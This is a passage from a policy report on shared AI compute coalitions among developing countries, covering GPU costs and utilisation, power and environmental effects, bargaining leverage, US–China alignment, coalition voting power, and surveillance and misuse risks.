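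The EU plans larger "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI processors and a cost of €4–5 billion, but there are doubts about demand. Interface argues in an earlier brief that only leading AI laboratories generate enough work for such sites and that Europe has just one, Mistral. It recommends combining the demand of many smaller users instead. The timetable has slipped repeatedly, and Latvia and Estonia have left a joint bid with Poland, Lithuania and Czechia. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) came out in August, but there is no public sign of a winner. The Council of the EU expects even the most advanced AI Factories to develop mainly mid-range models, so developing countries with less money are unlikely to reach the frontier by copying them.

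### Steady money, chips and electricity

A coalition needs money to replace its chips as well as to buy the first ones. Meeting Gitau's estimate of Africa's need would take 408 GPUs. If each GPU costs $60,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run, as assumed earlier, and is replaced every five years, the total would be $6.9 million a year. Five governments could pay $1.4 million each, but they would have to do so every year, including after elections and in recessions.

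Few of the cases come close to this. India plans to buy five years of GPU time for its own users, which covers roughly one generation of chips. Latam-GPT's Azure credits and the hours from Cineca will run out. WAICO's annual contributions could provide steady funding if the Council chose to spend them on compute. The Africa AI Fund has only a target so far.

Import permission is less of a problem for now, provided that no embargoed country or Chinese company takes part in the purchase.

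The 408 GPUs would need about half a megawatt, or up to one megawatt with cooling, which most national grids could supply. Power cuts are a greater worry. If the power fails for an hour each day and a training job saves its progress every four hours, the job loses that hour plus, on average, two hours of unsaved work, or an eighth of the day. Saving every half hour would reduce the loss to about 5% of the day, and batteries could prevent most of it. A site on a poor grid could also join distributed training that continues when one member drops out. But public services that answer users all day need reliable power, so the coalition should run them elsewhere.

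### How idle time raises the cost

Most of the cost of a GPU is the same whether anyone uses it or not. With the prices above, each one costs $17,000 a year, including money set aside to replace it. The cost of a useful hour is therefore:

cost per useful GPU-hour = $17,000 ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

| Utilisation | Cost per useful GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.94 |
| 80% | $2.43 |
| 60% | $3.23 |
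| 40% | $4.85 |
| 20% | $9.70 |
| 10% | $19.41 |

A coalition would have to keep its own GPUs busy at least 71% of the time to beat October's world rental price of $2.74 an hour, but only 14% of the time to match the African price of $13.55. The $5,000 for running costs would be a little lower for an idle machine, but not enough to change this pattern. Owning machines therefore makes most sense for work that has to stay in Africa.

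Utilisation can be low because GPUs have not been assigned or because users do not run the ones they have. India's figures allow a rough comparison. The mission had assigned 38% of the GPUs that suppliers had committed, and users were running 59% of those, so overall utilisation was 22%. At this section's prices, a useful hour would cost $8.66. That would fall to $3.67 if the mission assigned 90% of the GPUs and users still ran 59% of them, or to $5.08 if it still assigned 38% but users ran them all. Faster approval would therefore save more than getting users to run every assigned GPU, assuming that enough users were waiting. Some of India's idle GPUs had not been installed, so the actual waste was smaller than these figures imply.

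Even a busy machine can produce little useful work. If a fifth of its running hours go to jobs that crash or have the wrong settings, the cost of each useful hour rises by another 25%.

Sangbu Kim of the World Bank would therefore start with how the compute will be used. At the New Delhi summit, he said that nobody could sustain a data-centre business in Africa without clear applications, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026). Cassava's site in Cape Town is reportedly full, which suggests that some demand already exists. A coalition could measure demand by collecting signed requests for GPU-hours before ordering chips.

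### Skilled users, rules and data laws

Several of the coalitions do better at building skills than at providing machines. They offer training places, shared expertise or practice in building a model. But newly trained people also need help when a computing job fails. Interface interviewed ten people in Poland, from organisations that included start-ups, industry bodies and an AI Factory host. Five preferred a managed service to direct access to the machines, five valued local support, and six said that data was a fundamental bottleneck.

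EuroHPC's 13 "AI Factory Antennas" may be a useful model for a coalition. An antenna is a national support centre that gives its users remote access to an AI Factory's supercomputer elsewhere. Togo or Namibia could open a similar office with a few engineers, and local users could run jobs on a cluster in another country. The office would cost much less than a cluster and could keep operating if the coalition changed suppliers.

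A coalition also needs to agree on rules for sharing GPU-hours before the first dispute. EuroHPC ties computing time to funding, which is simple, but that rule alone would leave the poorest members with very little. A common share, open to applicants from every member country, would help them. EuroHPC's board also monitors how much of the EU's time each country gets and can offer extra support to weaker users. MAITRI, the BRICS platform and Nigeria's proposal have no published rules for allotting time. India has published rules, but they are for domestic users. Whoever has the votes to change such rules will have a large say in who benefits.

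Data laws must allow at least some work to cross borders. EuroHPC's members share EU law on personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice can settle disputes over hosting agreements. African governments have no comparable system. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, warn that shared infrastructure is "not automatically cheaper or safer". They want members to agree in advance which law applies in a conflict, who can physically enter the site, and how a country can leave.

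### Water, energy and emissions

The environmental cost of a coalition depends heavily on where it puts the machines. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the water use and emissions of the same 1,024-GPU cluster in four countries. It starts from the rated power of Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server, 10.2 kilowatts, which gives 1.31 megawatts for the cluster. It adds 80% for cooling and other overheads, which is typical of company data centres in hot climates, and multiplies the resulting electricity use by the average emissions of each country's grid.

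| Country | Water per year with evaporative cooling (million litres) | Carbon dioxide per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Kenya's emissions are low because about 90% of its electricity comes from clean sources, mostly geothermal, hydro and wind. In Sweden the cluster would emit only 412 tonnes. Syed and colleagues present these figures for hypothetical clusters as order-of-magnitude estimates. The results for Kenya may be too favourable. Its water figure implies about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, below the range of 1.8–3.0 the study gives for evaporative cooling. Emissions could also be higher if Kenya had to burn more fuel to meet the extra demand.

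Water is a smaller problem at this scale than the totals suggest. Syed and colleagues compare the Emirati cluster's water consumption with the basic needs of 940 people, but fewer than 190 average UAE residents use the same amount, based on the paper's figure of more than 500 litres a day each. Immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in a bath of liquid, would cut the cluster's consumption to 0.57 million litres. Water would be a larger problem for a campus with millions of chips in the same desert.

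The study concludes that countries face a "trilemma" because none can maximise its control over AI, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. A country can't fully achieve all three goals, but a modest cluster in Kenya could do fairly well on each. By the study's estimates, running the 2.5 million GPU-hours that Africa needs would emit about 550 tonnes a year in Kenya, compared with 4,000 in Bangladesh.

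Syed and colleagues recommend shared regional facilities for countries with too little demand for their own. They also advise poorer countries to adapt small models instead of training frontier ones. In their example, adapting a small model uses about 1/40,000 as much energy, entirely because it takes fewer GPU-hours. The advice is therefore good only where a small model can do the task.

### Should households get the electricity first?

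About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and Syed and colleagues object that every megawatt for a data centre is one that homes, clinics and farms cannot use. They cite a $300 million American investment that created 31.3 megawatts of data-centre capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. They write that the same power could serve thousands of homes, which understates the number. If a household uses 50 kilowatt-hours a month, 31.3 megawatts running all year would supply about 457,000 households. Even the 1,024-GPU cluster would use as much electricity as 34,000 households.

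The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) argues that a data centre can help pay for new electricity supply. Governments could require developers to fund additional renewable power or grid improvements, and to reserve some compute for local start-ups and researchers. Countries with weak grids could use a data centre elsewhere in their region. A large customer that pays its bills could also help a utility finance power lines to villages that lack them, which cancelling the data centre would not do.

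Whether this reply holds depends on what the contract requires. The institute itself warns that new power projects for data centres often supply nobody else, and that governments compete for investors with tax breaks and weaker environmental rules. Where power is already rationed, households have a better claim to it than the data centre until the new supply is running. A government can enforce that priority by connecting the data centre in stages as new capacity comes online.

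Even the 408 GPUs would use as much electricity as about 14,000 households. The host country would have to supply all of it, while most of the users might be abroad. The other members should therefore help pay for the host's new power supply or give the host extra GPU-hours in return.

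## How coalitions would change the distribution of power

The 408 GPUs that would meet Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's research needs would cost about $24 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or $24 million every four hours or so. Orders the size of Africa's would not give a coalition much leverage over chip makers, but its members may have electricity, customers or minerals that suppliers want. A shared cluster would also shift power among the members, and between governments and the people they rule.

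### How small the orders are

Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. To give a sense of the scale of the market, the last column of the table shows how long Broadcom took, at that rate, to ship the same amount of compute.

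| | H100-equivalents | Broadcom's shipping time |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs to meet Gitau's estimate of African need | 408 | 27 minutes |
| Cassava's machine in Cape Town | 1,984 | 2 hours |
| India's shared GPUs, if all were as fast as H100s | 38,231 | 42 hours |
| OpenAI's compute, December 2025 | 1.7 million | 80 days |

The world's AI compute totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. India's pool would be 0.2% of that.

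The biggest buyers can also bargain in ways that a coalition can't. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so Google can turn down a high price from Nvidia. Sellers also have plenty of other customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. A coalition that buys the same amount of computing power every year would also become a less important customer. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, the coalition's share of sales would fall by 60% a year.

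An order for 408 GPUs would hardly matter to Nvidia, but it would fill a fifth of Cassava's Cape Town machine. Group purchasing can therefore win better terms from a small regional cloud company.

### What governments can offer besides money

Access to a large market has probably brought the most investment so far. In the opinion piece *India, AI and America’s new 'Global South' strategy*, Ratna reports that companies announced over $250 billion in AI deals in New Delhi and treats the sum as a sign of confidence in American policy. India's size explains the deals at least as well. Sharma and Munga (2026) argue in *South-South AI Collaboration* that India can decide who uses private companies' GPUs, and at what price, because it has a large budget, technical talent and bargaining power. They doubt that many smaller countries could finance the same scheme alone.

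Several small countries could imitate India by attaching the same condition to all their government contracts. For example, any cloud company that sold to one of them would have to reserve GPU-hours for researchers in all of them. Their threat to buy elsewhere would be credible, at least for models. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release. But the condition would fail if one country dropped it to attract a data centre.

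Electricity is the next most useful asset. Kazakhstan has cheap power, and in 2026 its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley" (*As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, Associated Press via AsiaOne, 2026). Kenya's geothermal power was not enough to get the Olkaria project built without a payment guarantee, so electricity works best when a country has more to offer investors. Each data centre goes to one country, so neighbours have a reason to undercut one another.

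A coalition could instead agree on minimum terms for hosting data centres. If the host of a 100-megawatt data centre reserved 1% of its roughly 40,000 GPUs for researchers across the region, they would get 400, almost exactly the number needed according to Gitau's figure. That is a small concession to ask of a company that needs a site and a grid connection, and it would give African researchers more GPUs than most of the coalitions have.

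Countries with critical minerals have gained political attention, but they are not known to have gained any GPU-hours in return for them. Kazakhstan is a potential source of critical minerals, and Indonesia has nickel and copper. The United States wants to secure such supplies and keep them from China. A mineral producer could ask for compute in return, but an export ban aimed at AI companies would also hurt its other customers, because many industries buy nickel and copper.

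Owning data gives institutions control over how it is used, but less bargaining power. The institutions that contributed to Latam-GPT generally kept ownership of their collections and licensed them for defined uses, according to Sharma and Munga. A foreign developer might offer GPU-hours in exchange for such material, though there is no public example. Publishing the whole corpus would make it most useful to the region's own developers, but the partners would then lose this leverage.

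Votes in international bodies look like the weakest form of leverage. Developing countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly and can use it to create a forum or request a fund, but they cannot make rich countries pay for either. No government is known to have obtained compute in exchange for its vote. China wanted many signatories for WAICO, which may have helped poorer countries secure its 5,000 training places, but there is no evidence of a trade.

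### Joining one side or both

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group it launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and minerals. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a related statement on AI opportunity. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India was one of the 35. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the group "very flexible" at the time.

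Some analysts think that competition between America and China strengthens other countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that China has to court other countries because it lacks America's network of allies, which gives power to "swing countries". *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) adds India and the Gulf states to the suppliers that developing countries can choose from. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, recommends the example of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which in 2024 made plans to cooperate on AI with both powers.

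Washington's position has since hardened. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories, in a report republished as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Reuters could not establish when or in what form the department would send it. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the draft as saying that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". By October the department was making the same argument in public. Li Yong, a Chinese trade expert, told Qi and Yin that such demands could produce two separate sets of AI standards and applications.

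Kazakhstan is the clearest test, because in August it was the only country known to be in both groups. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. AsiaOne still described it as a member of both in late October, so the threat had not yet forced it out. It is harder to tell whether double membership benefits Kazakhstan, because Chinese investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, before it joined either group, and its cheap power might have attracted Nvidia anyway. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, thinks the country is in a "very precarious spot".

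Other governments mix suppliers without joining both groups. Saudi Arabia's Humain has a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom has a deal for Nvidia's chips. Indonesia has joined WAICO but wants to work with both sides and "choose the best system", according to Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government. Singapore is considering joining WAICO, and Anthropic is setting up an office there.

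Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a way to think about this choice. They describe openness to foreign partners as a number O between 0, complete isolation, and 1. Its benefits, g ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as O rises, while the cost of exposure, pO, grows steadily. If a government gives self-reliance a weight α and exposure a weight λ, its best choice, unless this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, is:

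O = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1/k

A government that worries more about exposure should therefore be less open, but it should rarely cut itself off completely. In the formula, a government can adjust its openness gradually. An American ultimatum removes that option, because a country could lose all the benefits of Pax Silica by adding one more partnership with China.

Suppose a country values its American partnership at 10 and a Chinese one at 6, and Washington would expel it for joining both with probability q. Joining both is then worth 10(1 − q) + 6, which is more than 10 as long as q is below 60%. A coalition whose members all joined both partnerships could lower q, since Washington would lose more by expelling ten countries than by expelling one. But if one power led the coalition, or its members bought all their machines from one side, that solidarity would make it harder for any member to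 change course.

Countries can hedge between the United States and China more easily on models than on chips. A country can keep a Chinese and an American model on the same server, but only the United States and its partners can supply the most advanced chips in quantity. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that the prospect of American chips has moved some Gulf AI companies towards American partners, while Chinese networks in the region keep running. Coalitions that neither power leads, such as Latam-GPT or Nigeria's proposed pool, give their members the most room to hedge. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) likewise concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete sovereignty but need not depend on Washington or Beijing.

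### Votes, hosts and outsiders

Coalition members that escape a larger power's control may still come under the control of their biggest partner. Suppose Nigeria pays 50% of the cost of a cluster, Kenya 30% and Senegal 20%, each has votes in proportion to its payment, and a decision needs more than 50% of the votes. Nigeria can win with either partner's support, but Kenya and Senegal together have exactly 50%, so they cannot win without Nigeria.

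A member is decisive when a winning group would lose without it. Nigeria is decisive in all three winning groups, while Kenya and Senegal are each decisive only when paired with Nigeria alone. Nigeria therefore has three of the five decisive cases, and Kenya and Senegal have one each. By this measure, which political scientists call the Banzhaf index, Kenya has no more influence than Senegal even though it pays 50% more. Small changes in the rules can change the index a lot.

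| Shares of Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal | Votes needed | Times Nigeria is decisive | Times Kenya is decisive | Times Senegal is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | More than 50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 49, 30, 21 | More than 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50, 30, 20 | At least 75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | All 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Nigeria gave up a single percentage point, all three countries would have equal influence, because any two could outvote the third. Raising the threshold to 75% to protect small members would instead leave Senegal with no influence while it paid a fifth of the bill. Requiring two of the three countries to agree, as well as an ordinary majority, would change nothing, since Nigeria already needs a partner. The index treats every combination as equally likely, but in practice Kenya would have more influence than Senegal if Nigeria usually agreed with Kenya.

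Each country should calculate its voting power before it signs, because a larger contribution may not increase it. WAICO avoids this problem by giving every member one vote, but its largest funders may be reluctant to pay for compute that others control.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's work to this kind of arrangement. Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had long managed together. In the successful ones, users tended to define who belonged, match what people took to what they contributed, and let most of those affected help change the rules. Allocating votes in proportion to money fits the second condition but can easily violate the third. A coalition could meet both by tying some GPU-hours to payment and requiring unanimity to change the allocation rules, though any one member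 could then block a sensible reform.

The host country has power beyond its vote because its government controls the electricity, the visas for engineers and the police who can enter the building. In the example, Senegal could shut the cluster down if it were the host, even if it had the weakest vote. The other members can protect themselves by keeping copies of their data and models elsewhere and by agreeing in advance what the host owes them if it interrupts the service.

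South Africa already shares its Centre for High Performance Computing with researchers from the rest of the Southern African Development Community, according to Sharma and Munga. This gives researchers in smaller countries access to a machine that their governments might not be able to sustain. The arrangement can benefit those countries, but South Africa funds and oversees the centre, so they would have little recourse if South Africa needed the whole machine for itself.

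Countries outside a coalition could end up worse off. Mauritius, South Africa, Nigeria, Rwanda, Kenya and Egypt already attract a disproportionate share of American and Chinese AI investment in Africa, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*. Nigeria's proposed pool would include three of them. If such a coalition reserved a fifth of a data centre that was already full, a university in Malawi or Chad would wait longer for a GPU. A long contract that paid for new machines would do less harm, and could help outsiders if the supplier installed more than the coalition needed. Members could open a small share of their computing hours to applicants from any poor country.

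### Surveillance, military use and oversight

A cluster can strengthen a government against its own citizens, and this takes far less compute than training a frontier model. About 200 GPUs could serve a small model to Nigeria's 110 million internet users. The government could instead use them to scan about 1,000 tokens of each user's messages a day and flag any that criticised it. It would also need access to the messages, which encryption can prevent, but it would no longer need thousands of people to read them.

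Pooling could make this danger harder to control, though it does not create it, since most governments could buy 200 GPUs without a coalition. If a Kenyan agency processed Kenyan citizens' data on a machine in Lagos, a Kenyan court might have trouble obtaining the records, and a Nigerian court might have no reason to ask for them. But a coalition could also be a check on its members if each had the right to see what the others were running.

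Military use is just as hard to separate from civilian use. The WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI, but a model that counts cattle in satellite images can be adapted to count tanks with a little more training. Barring defence ministries from applying for GPU-hours would stop the most obvious projects, but a university could still train a model and pass it on to the army. The other members might also disagree on what to ban, since some might want the cluster for their own defence.

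One of Ostrom's conditions is that the people who monitor a shared resource answer to its users. That helps when a member takes more than its share, but the cluster's users are governments, companies and researchers, not the people whose messages a government uses it to read. Those people need a separate body to act on their behalf, with members whom the host government cannot dismiss. Its inspectors could examine a random sample of jobs, hear complaints from anyone in a member country and suspend an agency's access. The coalition could also publish the name of every public body that used the cluster, along with its GPU-hours and stated purpose.

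Inspectors who check a hospital's computing job may see patients' records. They would therefore need strict confidentiality rules, and could start with logs and open the data only if they had grounds for suspicion. None of the developing-country coalitions has announced an independent inspection body. Now is the easiest time to agree on one, because most coalitions have no shared machines to inspect yet.

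An article on Lawfare, an American website about national security law, argues that the United States should invest in AI partnerships with developing countries, partly because Chinese and covert Russian influence might otherwise make authoritarian forms of AI governance the default. American involvement could help if it came with public safeguards. But changing suppliers would not by itself stop a government from misusing its GPUs, because it could use either Nvidia H100s or Huawei chips to read private messages.

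### Concentration and misuse

A larger dispute is whether more countries should have frontier AI at all. One side fears that a few companies and two states could gain economic or military dominance, decide who may use the strongest models, and leave everyone else unable to resist or even to check what the models do. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and governments that expect to lose have reason to want their own capability.

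The other side fears misuse. A model that can find software flaws or help with dangerous biology becomes riskier as more people control a copy, because any one of them might misuse it or let someone steal it. If each holder had an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of the model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5% a year with five holders and 18% with 20. The real probabilities are unknown and would differ between a well-guarded laboratory and a new government data centre.

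A coalition may be safer in this respect than separate national programmes. If ten countries share one secure site, they add one holder of model weights instead of ten, although more people will have access to the site. The case for spreading capability also depends on whether countries get the weights themselves or only the use of a model. A coalition could let its members' researchers use a strong model for testing and defence without letting any of them remove the weights from the site.

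How much either concern matters depends on the scale:

| H100-equivalents | What they make possible | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Running one of the best open-weight models | Misuse by anyone who has downloaded it |
| About 200 | Screening the messages of 110 million people | Surveillance |
| About 53,000 | Repeating Grok 4's training computation in nine months | Another holder of a frontier model, by 2025 standards |
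| 600,000 to 1.7 million | What each of five leading developers used in December 2025 | Concentration |

Most of the pools that developing countries are planning exceed the first two of these levels but fall short of the third. The 408 GPUs would take 97 years to perform the computation used to train Grok 4. They could be used to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model through further training, but anyone could do that by renting a few servers, so a coalition adds little to that risk. India's pool comes closest to the third level, but by the time it finished a training run the size of Grok 4's, the frontier would have moved well beyond Grok 4.

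The misuse argument would apply to a smaller coalition if a developer let it host a restricted model such as Claude Mythos. A few servers might be enough to run the model, so the site's security would matter much more than the number of GPUs.

Coalitions of this size would not reduce concentration much either. A coalition would have had to buy about 286,000 H100s, for $17 billion at Cassava's cost, to lower the five largest American owners' share of the world's AI compute from 71% to 70% at the end of 2025, assuming nobody else bought any. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Developing countries could reduce their own dependence with a few hundred GPUs and a downloaded model, but the five companies would still own most of the world's compute.
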